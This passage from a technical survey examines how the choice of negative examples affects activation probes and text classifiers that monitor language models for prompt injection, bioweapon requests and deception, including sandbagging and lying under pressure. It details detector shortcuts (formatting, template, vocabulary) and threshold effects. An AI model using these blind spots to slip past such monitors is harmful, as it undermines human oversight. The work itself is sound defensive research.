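Kale and Vishwanath also tested each addition to the training data separately, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. This is the most direct comparison of random and matched negatives among these studies. Without additions, the probe flagged 57% of clean twins in familiar applications. Adding twins cut that to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut it only to 45%. Both sets came from attack-free runs of the same tasks, so the larger drop was due to matching positions.

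Each kind of negative mostly removed the shortcut it was built to remove. Adding only look-alikes, which target the formatting shortcut, cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the twins. With only twins added, it still flagged 89% of the look-alikes.

Even within formatting, the correction only partly carried over to new templates. AgentDojo has six attack templates, and all the training look-alikes used just one of them. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the template used in training. The same classifier trained on standard data flagged 92%. The researchers suggest making look-alikes in every template.

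Look-alikes also reduced detection. In new applications, adding them alone cut the detection of plain-text attacks from 87% to 60%, while adding twins alone cut it to 76%. This fits the earlier account of negatives that are too close. A look-alike shares nearly everything with an attack except the request, so it lowers the scores of genuine attacks whose request is less familiar. Adding the ordinary moments of clean runs without any look-alikes gave the highest detection of successful attacks in new applications, 97%, compared with 82% for the full mixture. But that version also flagged 65% of look-alikes at the default threshold, so a builder would need to know how often such text appears.

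The choice of threshold can hide the same shortcuts. If a team sets the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe catches 87% of successful attacks there and the matched probe catches 74%, with a similar rate of false alarms. Most clean twins already score below a threshold that strict, so removing the position shortcut helps little more. At the default threshold of 0.5, removing it helps a lot. If 1% of tool outputs contained attacks, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications to a slower second check, while the matched probe would send 74,000.

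These figures are limited as evidence about real agents for two reasons. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's bank account or email address within an application, so a probe could recognise some attacks in familiar applications by that string. Also, the attacks that probes missed often didn't fool the agent. For four of the six models, the agent fell for a much smaller share of the attacks that the matched probe missed in new applications than of those it caught. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agent fell for 8% of the missed attacks and 49% of the caught ones.

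### Biological vocabulary and the training objective

Kale and Vishwanath changed the examples and held the classifier fixed, whereas *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) mostly changed the classifier and held the examples fixed. It studied streaming probes meant to flag requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. These probes score a conversation token by token as it unfolds, and they tend to flag harmless expert conversations full of biological terms.

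According to He and colleagues, the cause lies partly in how a probe learns from labels. A person or a model labels a whole exchange as harmful or harmless without marking which tokens made it harmful, and exchanges in this field average about 3,000 tokens. The researchers' main baseline, an earlier method, averages the token scores in each window of 16 tokens and weights each window's training penalty by e raised to its score, so windows with high scores dominate the training penalty. If a pathogen's name is enough to give one window of every harmful exchange a high score, the probe can satisfy the training objective with the name alone.

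Suppose a harmful exchange has eight windows, one scoring 10 and seven scoring −2. The top window receives more than 99.99% of the weight, and the penalty is practically zero, so training does almost nothing to raise the other seven scores. He and colleagues instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows before they calculate the penalty. The average here is (10 − 14)/8 = −0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.97, so training continues to adjust the weights until more of the exchange scores high.

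For a *harmless* exchange with the same scores, the earlier method gives a penalty of about 10 and the new average only 0.47, so averaging alone penalises an isolated false spike less. He and colleagues add a second penalty to harmless exchanges, which grows with the variance of the window scores and would contribute about 0.33 here. They don't apply it to harmful exchanges, where the evidence may legitimately appear in separate places. Applying it to every exchange usually lowered performance. Real windows also overlap, so one extreme token can raise the scores of 16 windows in a row, and high scores in eight windows may all come from the same piece of evidence.

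He et al. measured the results with *log-space AUROC*, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives each tenfold range equal weight. Random guessing would score about 2%. With Llama-3.1-8B on two biological test sets, the earlier method scored 65.35%, averaging raised this to 78.83%, and the variance penalty raised it to 82.15%. The other two models gained 14 and 20 percentage points. Ordinary AUROC rose by less than one point on Llama, from 97.40% to 98.21%, because it gives little weight to low false-positive rates. They also report a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This is probably a difference in percentage points, as is the 16.80% they report for the log-space gain.

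#### Whether better negatives would have been enough

He and colleagues argue that benign training data alone doesn't solve the problem, because an earlier production-oriented system had trained on plenty of harmless expert text and still raised false alarms. They don't report an experiment that varies the amount or closeness of the harmless data. Their results show that a better objective helps when the data stay the same, but not that better data would have failed.

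Their chemistry experiments offer a hint in the other direction. A language model wrote the training questions in pairs, with a harmful request and a legitimate scientific question on a related topic for every combination of a safety rule, a persona and a situation. The harmless questions are effectively matched negatives. With them in the training set, the new objective improved the average score by only 1.7 to 2.8 points across the three models. One explanation worth testing is that the matched negatives had already provided most of the benefit, but the result doesn't prove this because the domains also differ in other ways, including the test data and the activations the probes read.

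The same chemistry tests show how much the *evaluation* negatives affect a probe's score. He and colleagues tested one Llama probe on the same 895 harmful requests against several harmless sets. Its log-space AUROC was 87.63% against random chatbot conversations on other subjects and 68.00% against harmless chatbot conversations about chemistry. Against university and school science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, it was 99.87%, even though many of those questions concern chemistry. A shared topic is therefore not enough to make a negative hard. The chemistry conversations also share the harmful requests' format, in which a user asks a chatbot for help.

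For biology, the researchers built a more direct test of the vocabulary shortcut. They placed 64 terms strongly linked to biological weapons into harmless requests such as crossword clues, typo corrections and translations. A language model then screened out anything even slightly suspicious, which left 448 prompts. Every probe's AUROC dropped on this set. The new objective beat the earlier method by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3-8B, and ranked second among the methods on both models. The AUROC of a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so linear probes aren't the only detectors with this weakness.

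Requiring sustained evidence doesn't remove every error. The new probe didn't flag a novelist's request for invented disease names, which the earlier method had flagged. But most probes still flagged players who wanted advice on a game about spreading a virus, and performance still fell on long expert discussions. A professional conversation can contain sensitive terms throughout, so an objective that counts suspicious-looking windows can't distinguish it from a harmful one unless each window's score also reflects what the speaker wants. To learn that, the probe needs examples that use the same vocabulary for different purposes.

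### Contrasting prompts in deception probes

Deception is a useful case because researchers can hold the text fixed while changing the negatives. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs in which a language model's reply was the same factual statement and only the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the conversation, differed. In one common pair, the positive tells the model to pretend to be deceptive and the negative tells it to pretend to be honest. They also dropped the last five tokens of each reply so that a probe couldn't simply learn whether the finished statement was true.

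These pairs match almost perfectly on wording and topic, but they leave open which kind of honesty the probe should contrast with which kind of deception. The researchers wrote 16 pairs for different types of honesty and deception. The pair for *concealment* contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding it, and the pair for *dishonesty under pressure* contrasts stating an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. The researchers also wrote pairs for behaviours that aren't deceptive, such as joking or role-play, and pairs that only rephrased the general instruction.

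Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, training facts and ways of selecting tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. The contrast between the prompts therefore mattered far more than the subject of the statements. However, both halves of each pair changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

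The researchers then tested the probes on ten data sets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive replies. The general pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific pair for each data set gave 0.797, but the researchers made that choice using the test results, so this score is an upper bound on what careful matching could achieve with these pairs.

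| Test data | General pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The value of 0.374 means that the general probe usually ranked honest replies above deceptive ones in the pressure test. Natarajan and colleagues give an example that may explain why. A system prompt casts the model as a spokesperson for an aircraft maker and tells it to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks about a known safety problem, and the model answers truthfully. The general probe flags the answer, but a probe trained on outright lies doesn't. The general probe may respond to a conflict with the assigned role, or to role-play itself, since it also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

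Two further checks suggest that the prompts do match types of deception, but only loosely. On synthetic data made for each of the 16 types, the intended probe ranked among the top three for 8 types, compared with about three types by chance. It beat the general probe on 12. The probe that scored best on one half of a data set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Some probes produced nearly the same scores as each other, so the 16 names don't correspond to 16 separate signals.

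Natarajan and colleagues conclude that specific probes substantially reduce the burden of false positives, citing the rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. That rise can't establish their conclusion, because they set no alarm threshold and report no false-positive rate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.697 would usually make many errors at any threshold. The experiment does show that a probe labelled "deception" may miss a particular kind of deception, or even score it in the wrong direction, because of the contrast its builder chose.

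### Hard negatives in a text classifier

The most discouraging result about hard negatives comes from text classifiers, not activation probes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three prompt-injection detectors that read only the prompt's text. Two were fine-tuned small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, and the third was a logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies. The training set had about 27,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmless.

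The researchers tested the detectors on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble injections. The *curated* set has 600 prompts that the researchers wrote under fixed guidelines, with equal numbers on topics such as security education, attack analysis and fiction. The *external* set has 872 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. A topic filter selected prompts that mention security, system prompts or similar matters, without using any detector's output. Two people labelled a sample of 200 prompts from the combined set as harmless or not and agreed on 199, so mislabelled attacks can't account for the error rates below.

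| Detector, at a threshold of 0.5 | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | External set flagged | Curated set flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency regression | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

Shire and Kim then retrained the two fine-tuned models with extra hard negatives, which are harmless prompts with features typical of injections. False alarms nearly disappeared on the curated set, but most remained on the 872 external prompts, where the rate was still far above the researchers' target of 10%. Adding a larger pool of hard negatives didn't help, and both models showed the same pattern. Performance on ordinary test prompts didn't measurably decline. The hard negatives resembled the curated prompts in style, so testing on the curated set alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

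Changing the threshold didn't fix the original detectors either. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for five training runs of each detector, and none gave both a false positive rate of at most 10% on the external set and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data. In one DeBERTa run, the errors were confident and far from the boundary. The detector gave 32% of the harmless look-alikes in the two sets combined an injection probability of at least 0.9, and gave most of the rest a probability below 0.1.

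A list of fixed keywords and patterns flagged only 3.5% of ordinary injections and no ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless ones. Security vocabulary alone therefore accounts for some of the difficulty. Shire and Kim hypothesise that the trained detectors rely on such surface features. They didn't try hard negatives from the same kind of public source as the external prompts, so better-matched negatives might still fix the problem.

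#### Whether activation probes would behave the same way

Probes probably have a similar weakness. The density-ratio argument applies to any classifier that learns from positives and negatives, whether its inputs are words or activations. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a word-frequency classifier on their own data, and it showed the same formatting shortcut. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained with standard negatives, and 4% when trained with matched negatives. The fine-tuned classifier that He and colleagues tested made errors on biological keywords, much as their probes did.

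But a probe uses activations in which the network has already combined each word with its context. These may represent something like "this text gives the agent an order" in a form that survives a change of wording. Kale and Vishwanath's figures lend this some support. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, their matched probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the word-frequency classifier caught 38%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the word-frequency classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The probe's advantage therefore came from its scores keeping a more consistent scale across applications. The comparison may also make the probe look better than it would against a fine-tuned model like DeBERTa, which also processes words in context.

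The matched probe's low false-positive rates in new applications, 6% on twins and 10% on look-alikes, don't show how it would do on hard negatives written in a different style. The applications had new tools and tasks, but the look-alikes used the same block as in training, and their sentences came from the other half of the same pool of 80. The jump from 11% to 49% when the template changed is a closer comparison to what Shire and Kim did, and is consistent with their result. A proper test would train a probe on one author's hard negatives and measure its false-positive rate on harmless text from real emails, files and web pages.

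### Where the studies agree and differ

In all three studies that measured performance on different kinds of harmless text, detectors looked much better when tested on ordinary negatives than on close ones. Adding negatives to the training data also helped most on text similar to those negatives. The deception study fits this pattern less directly because it measured how well each contrast transferred to different kinds of lie and didn't vary the harmless text.

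A stricter threshold often made up for poor negatives in the AgentDojo experiments, but no threshold sufficed in *PIDS-Bench*. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as harmless in each test. The clean twins in AgentDojo are ordinary bills or emails, which a strict threshold easily excludes, while *PIDS-Bench* includes questions about how injections work, which share their vocabulary with attacks. In AgentDojo, a strict threshold set on the training applications kept false alarms on normal outputs low, but the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications and 52% in new ones. The matched probe flagged 2% and 12%.

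The studies also differ in their emphasis on data and training method. Kale and Vishwanath got their lower false-positive rates from the data and most of their gain in recall from the classifier. He et al. improved detection at low false-positive rates by changing the objective. These results are compatible, but no study compared ordinary and matched negatives under both the old and the new objective, so it is unknown how much of the improvement from a better objective would remain with matched negatives.

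## How many negatives to use, and how the sample changes the probe

Probes trained on the same network, with the same positives and the same source of random negatives, can still differ because each uses a different sample of those negatives. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *FastCAV*. For each visual concept, they kept 60 concept images fixed, drew 30 sets of 60 random photographs, and computed one concept activation vector (CAV) against each set. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

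In ResNet-50, CAVs from a support vector machine, the linear classifier most often used for this purpose, had an average similarity of only 0.40, compared with 0.82 for CAVs from a difference of means. Part of the gap comes from randomness in the support vector machine's fitting procedure. Both methods separated concept images from random ones about equally well, with accuracies of 87% and 89%, so checking only accuracy wouldn't reveal that the direction was unstable.

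### Why more negatives steady the direction

The effect of sample size is easiest to see for a difference of means. If the positives stay fixed, only the average of the N random negatives changes from one draw to the next. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance of each entry by N, so the total variance of the direction is

tr(Σ)/N,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the individual entries among random inputs. Doubling N halves it.

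This total can be large when activations have many entries. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each with a variance of 1, and the true centres of the two classes are 5 units apart. With 60 negatives, the sampling noise has a squared length of about 4,096/60 = 68, compared with 25 for the true difference. Two builders' directions then have a cosine similarity of about 25/(25 + 68) = 0.27. Each probe is still right about 90% of the time with a threshold midway between the true centres, because the noise is spread over thousands of entries. With 6,000 negatives, the similarity rises to 0.97 and the error rate falls from about 10% to 0.7%.

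Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N for penalized logistic regression and for the hinge loss that support vector machines use. They tested this on images, text, census records and image-text models, with N between 10 and 300, and report that the variance falls roughly as predicted in every case. But for one layer of ResNet-50, where a 30-fold increase in N should cut the variance 30-fold, their fitted curves imply a cut of 21-fold for the difference of means, 7-fold for logistic regression and only 1.6-fold for the hinge loss. The random fitting procedure may explain the hinge loss result, since its noise doesn't shrink as N grows.

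More negatives can't remove the noise that comes from the positives. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, give the covariance of a difference of means when both sets are random samples:

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀,

with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. If the two classes have the same spread, a balanced set of n and n has a variance proportional to 2/n, and unlimited negatives bring it down only to 1/n. For this kind of probe, then, an endless supply of negatives is worth at most a doubling of both sets.

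The same formula suggests that the similarity of 0.82 above is inflated, because the 30 vectors shared their concept images. If concept images vary as much as random ones, drawing new concept images for each vector as well would lower the similarity to roughly 0.63.

### Scores that count how often a class responds

The influence score of Kim and colleagues, described in the first section, is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the network's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of this share fell at first as the number of negatives grew and then levelled off, even though the direction itself settles down.

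They attribute this to borderline pictures, for which a step along the concept's direction has almost no effect. The score records only whether the effect is positive or negative, so a small change in the direction can change how a borderline picture is counted. Suppose 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a clearly positive response to "striped", and the other 20 are borderline and all switch from negative to positive between two runs. The score then rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even if the two runs' directions are almost identical.

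Averaging the scores over s independent runs gives an average with 1/s the variance of a single score, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed budget of random examples into several modest sets for a stable influence score, and using one large set for a stable direction. A monitor needs a stable direction, but inputs that score near its threshold may still trigger one builder's probe and not another's.

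### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

A builder who wants to detect rare misconduct by a language model may have three confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary conversations. She could train a probe on all of them or discard most of the negatives to balance the set. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared these options on two tasks. The first was detecting spam in the Enron-Spam email collection with probes on Gemma-2-9b. The second was detecting dishonest answers with probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure a model to lie. The imbalanced sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the email probes on spam text messages, which were not in the training data.

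The table shows how much the larger negative sets changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron-Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
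| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With few positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on familiar data. With 50 or more positives, AUROC barely improved, although recall on MASK still rose by about as much as it did with fewer positives. Recall fell on text messages, perhaps because training on more emails helps the probe recognize ordinary email but does little to help it recognize ordinary text messages.

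The gains may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers selected the five designs by their AUROC over the same range of 1 to 10 positives. The tasks were also fairly easy, because spam is a simple concept for a modern model and the researchers kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. The negatives were emails like the positives, or honest answers from the same benchmark, rather than random texts from a broad range of sources.

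#### Generated positives and larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried adding synthetic spam positives, which they generated by showing the language model GPT-4o-mini 1 to 10 real ones and asking for new, varied examples. For the five best designs, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives would have. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best.

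Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 with generated emails usually made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, and they found that some of the generated emails were very similar. With 5 real positives and a factor of 20, GPT-4o-mini wrote 95 of the 100 positives and none of the negatives, so its style strongly predicts the "spam" label in training. Having the same model write ordinary emails as negatives might prevent this, but the study didn't test it. Detectors based on average activations worsened the most, while probes on sparse autoencoder features (a re-encoding of the activation in which most entries are zero) kept improving even at a factor of 20.

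Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, probes trained on 1 to 10 examples usually detected spam better in larger models. There were exceptions. For example, the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better on text messages than the probe on the 4-billion one. The researchers probed only one layer in each model, so some of the differences may reflect the choice of layer.

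### What the extra negatives do to the weights and the threshold

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the positives stay fixed and the number of negatives grows without limit. The weights settle on a useful value. If the negatives follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, that value is

w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀),

where x̄ is the average positive. This is the difference of means, corrected for how much each feature varies among ordinary inputs. Suppose the average positive is 2 units above the average negative both in length and on the concept, and that the two features are independent. If length has a variance of 4 among the negatives and the concept a variance of 1, their weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/1 = 2. Learning that length varies a lot in ordinary text takes many negatives but no additional positives.

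The formula also shows a drawback of extreme imbalance, which is that the positives affect the weights only through their average. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing the 608 with a single data point at their average hardly changed the weights. If a builder's few positives include both blunt and roundabout requests, a heavily imbalanced logistic regression is therefore fitted to something in between.

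As the number of negatives N grows, the weights settle, but the constant b in the score keeps falling, roughly as −log N. This is the log(n₁/n₀) term from the earlier formula. Owen's example has a single feature, with one positive at 1 and N negatives spread in a bell curve around 0. The first three columns of the table are his, and the last two follow from them.

| Negatives | Weight | b | Output for the one positive | Feature value needed for an output of 0.5 |
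|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | −3.19 | 17% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.07 | −5.15 | 1.7% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | −7.42 | 0.16% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | −12.01 | 0.002% | 12.0 |

The probe ranks inputs in the same order in every row. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, adding negatives reduces false positives and increases misses until the probe flags almost nothing. Tyagi and Heimersheim's results don't show this effect, because neither AUROC nor recall at a set false-positive rate depends on b.

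### Weighting, subsampling or moving the threshold

A builder can undo the shift in b in three ways. *Moving the threshold* leaves the probe as it is and flags inputs at a lower score. *Class weighting* multiplies the training penalty on each positive, usually by the ratio of negatives to positives. *Subsampling* discards some of the negatives.

Moving the threshold is the simplest correction for class imbalance, and it keeps all the information in the negatives. Weighting the positives by a factor k adds log k to the ideal score, so a weight equal to the ratio of negatives to positives cancels the imbalance term. In practice, weighting can also change the probe's direction. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives, so one unusual positive can change the direction a lot. Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weighting for their linear and sparse-autoencoder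 probes, and found that it worked better than drawing the positives more often during training.

For mild imbalance, the exact weight may matter little. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe on about 2.8 negatives per positive to predict errors in a model's reasoning. Positives had a weight of 3, and results were similar for weights from 2 to 5. But the study's metrics, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, don't depend on a threshold. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 increases the ideal score by log 2.5 = 0.92, which could still change the error rates of a monitor with a fixed threshold.

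Subsampling the negatives saves computation and often loses very little precision. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when positives are rare, the precision of the fitted weights depends on the number of positives, however large the full data set is. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this to a wider family of models. The loss from discarding negatives is therefore very small as long as the remaining negatives far outnumber the positives. For a difference of means with 100 positives, cutting 100,000 negatives to 1,000 raises the variance by about 10%, and cutting them to 100 doubles it.

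Wang also finds that after subsampling, fitting the remaining data without weights and then correcting b works better than weighting each remaining negative to account for those discarded. If the builder kept 1% of the negatives, the correction adds log 0.01 = −4.6 to b. Copying the positives to balance the data takes more computation and can make the estimates less precise. These proofs assume that the logistic model is correct and that the positives eventually become numerous compared with the features. A probe with 4,096 weights and 5 positives is far from meeting the second assumption, so Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments are more direct evidence for such cases.

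Weighting and subsampling need labels, so they cannot rebalance data for unsupervised methods, which look for a direction without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested such methods on imbalanced data. On school mathematics, two of them did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the unsupervised methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. A method that learned from a separate set of easier examples reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B.

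### What more random negatives cannot supply

Suppose one text in 10,000 from a general source is a matched negative for the pathogen probe, such as a virology lecture. A sample of 1,000 random texts contains 0.1 of them on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The builder needs about 30,000 texts for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and a million to expect 100.

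Even a million random negatives would barely change a linear probe, because only about 100 of them would be matched texts. In the earlier two-axis example, random negatives were centred on (0, 0) and matched negatives on (4, 0). If one negative in 10,000 is matched, the average negative moves to (0.0004, 0), and the probe still flags 91% of matched texts. A larger sample estimates that average more precisely but doesn't move it closer to the matched texts. More generally, Schnoor and colleagues point out that a concept vector can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept examples.

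The kind of negatives also mattered more than the number in Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection experiments. Training with clean twins removed far more false alarms on new twins than training with the same number of clean moments from other positions.

A builder can also draw the random negatives from a different source. At a company that sells software to biologists, where perhaps one harmless message in six is on topic, 1,000 random messages would include about 170 matched negatives. Some of the messages may be genuine requests for help with a pathogen, though, so someone has to check them before adding them to the training set as negatives.

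## Detectors built from class averages

A detector can be built by averaging the activations of the positive examples and of the negative examples separately, then scoring a new input by where it lies relative to those two averages, or centroids. This requires no classifier training, and in some tests it detects concepts as well as a trained classifier does. But an average captures only the centre of a set, and these detectors' errors come mostly from ignoring how the examples are distributed around it.

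### Four detectors and their thresholds

Write μ₁ for the centroid of the positives, μ₀ for the centroid of the negatives and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v.

The simplest detector measures *similarity to the positive centroid* alone, usually by cosine:

score = h·μ₁ / (‖h‖ ‖μ₁‖).

A detector built from class averages relies on the activations of inputs without the concept pointing in a different direction. The formula doesn't set a threshold, so the builder has to choose one by looking at example scores.

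A *nearest-centroid* detector flags an input when its activation h is closer to the average of the positives than to the average of the negatives (‖h − μ₁‖ < ‖h − μ₀‖). It assumes that both sets are round clouds with the same spread. If the negatives have a standard deviation of 2, the positives have one of 1, and the averages are 4 apart, a threshold halfway between them misses 2.3% of the positives but flags 16% of the negatives.

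The *difference of means* turns the two centroids into a direction:

score = (μ₁ − μ₀)·h.

Papers also call it a mass-mean probe, DiffMean or Pattern-CAV. The builder can put the threshold anywhere, but the usual choice is the score of the midpoint, (μ₁ − μ₀)·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. With that threshold it is the same detector as nearest centroid, because

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h − (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²),

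and the right-hand side is positive exactly when the score exceeds the midpoint's. The two detectors differ only if the builder moves the threshold or keeps more than two centroids.

The last method *corrects the difference of means by the inverse covariance*:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies within a class, and which numbers vary together. The method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It assumes that the two classes are Gaussian clouds with different centres and the same Σ, but the clouds needn't be round. Its threshold is the midpoint's score plus the log of the odds against the concept. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, the log term adds about 6.9 (log 999) to the threshold.

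### The component that all activations share

A language model's activations share a large common component, so any two of them point in roughly the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 by averaging the activations of each type of token and then averaging those averages. In GPT-2, the length of the overall average grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token type's average typically lies about 0.8 times that length from the overall average in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer.

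If these deviations are unrelated, two token types whose deviations are r times as long as the common component have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + r²). That gives 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3, whatever the tokens mean. Individual activations vary more than averages, so their similarities will be lower, but still far from zero.

Adding a third number to the two-axis example, 10 for every input, shows the effect on a detector. The positives' centre is now (10, 4, 2), with the topic and concept values in second and third place. Its cosine similarity is 0.91 with the centre of the random negatives, (10, 0, 0), and 0.98 with the centre of the matched negatives, (10, 4, 0). The order is still right, but all the useful differences lie between 0.91 and 1. A threshold of 0.9, which sounds strict, would flag nearly everything near these centres.

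The standard remedy is to subtract a background mean from every activation before comparing activations. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) introduced this step for steering and found that it helped at GPT-J's best layer, though not at every layer. Subtracting the mean suits concepts with no obvious opposite, because it needs only positive examples and a general collection of text. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) says the background should be a broader dataset that represents the model's general activation space.

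However, subtracting a background mean from the positive centroid gives a difference of means with the background texts as the negatives, so the choice of background affects the detector. Centring on web text amounts to using random negatives, even if the builder never labelled any. In the example, subtracting the random texts' mean leaves (0, 4, 2), which still has a similarity of 0.89 with the matched negatives' centre. Subtracting the matched texts' mean leaves (0, 0, 2), which is the concept alone.

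A difference of means needs no such step, since any constant offset appears in both averages and cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes. The offset still adds the same amount to every dot-product score, so zero isn't a meaningful threshold, and it lengthens h, which shrinks the cosine between h and the concept direction.

### Averaging different kinds of negatives

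Earlier, the two-axis example used either random negatives, centred on (0, 0), or matched negatives, centred on (4, 0). A sensible builder would mix them. If half are of each kind, their centroid is (2, 0), between the two groups, where few of the negatives are. The positives are still centred on (4, 2), so the direction is (2, 2), the midpoint is (3, 1), and the detector flags an input when

2 × topic + 2 × concept > 8.

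The centre of the matched negatives scores exactly 8, the threshold, so the detector flags half of them. The detector flags only 0.2% of random negatives, but those were always easier to reject.

A linear classifier doesn't have to be based on the centroids. For example, the rule topic + 4 × concept > 8 performs somewhat worse on random negatives and positives but flags far fewer matched negatives. The table compares this rule with the difference of means and two other detectors built from averages.

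| Rule | Positives missed | Random negatives flagged | Matched negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, midpoint | 8% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Inverse-covariance correction, midpoint | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| topic + 4 × concept > 8 | 17% | 3% | 17% |
| Nearest of three centroids | 16% | 0.7% | 16% |

Raising the threshold doesn't fix a poor direction. With a threshold high enough to flag only 17% of the matched negatives, the difference-of-means probe would miss 33% of the positives.

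The covariance correction recovers part of the loss. Mixing two groups with different topics makes topic vary a lot among the negatives, so dividing by the variance reduces topic's weight to a third of the concept's. This calculation averages the covariances of the positives and the negatives.

The detector in the last row of the table keeps a separate centroid for each kind of negative and flags an input only if the positive centroid is nearest. This rule has two straight boundaries instead of one, so it can reject cookery texts by topic and virology lectures by the absence of a request. It needs no training, but the builder must know which negatives belong together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that, in general, a logistic regression can find a better direction when the classes aren't best separated by their means.

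### Concepts with more than one cluster

Averaging the positives causes misses in the same way. Suppose that 90% of the positives are blunt requests, centred on (4, 0) in a different pair of numbers, and 10% are requests hidden in stories, centred on (0, 4). Inputs without the concept are centred on (0, 0), and every group has a variance of 1 in each number. The positive centroid is (3.6, 0.4), close to the blunt requests. With a midpoint threshold, the difference of means misses 1.5% of the blunt requests and 91% of the hidden ones. Overall recall is still about 90%, so you couldn't see the problem from that figure alone.

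If the detector has a separate centroid for each of the two kinds of request and flags any input that is closer to either centroid than to the negatives, it misses about 2% of each kind. The false-positive rate rises only from 3.5% to 4.5%.

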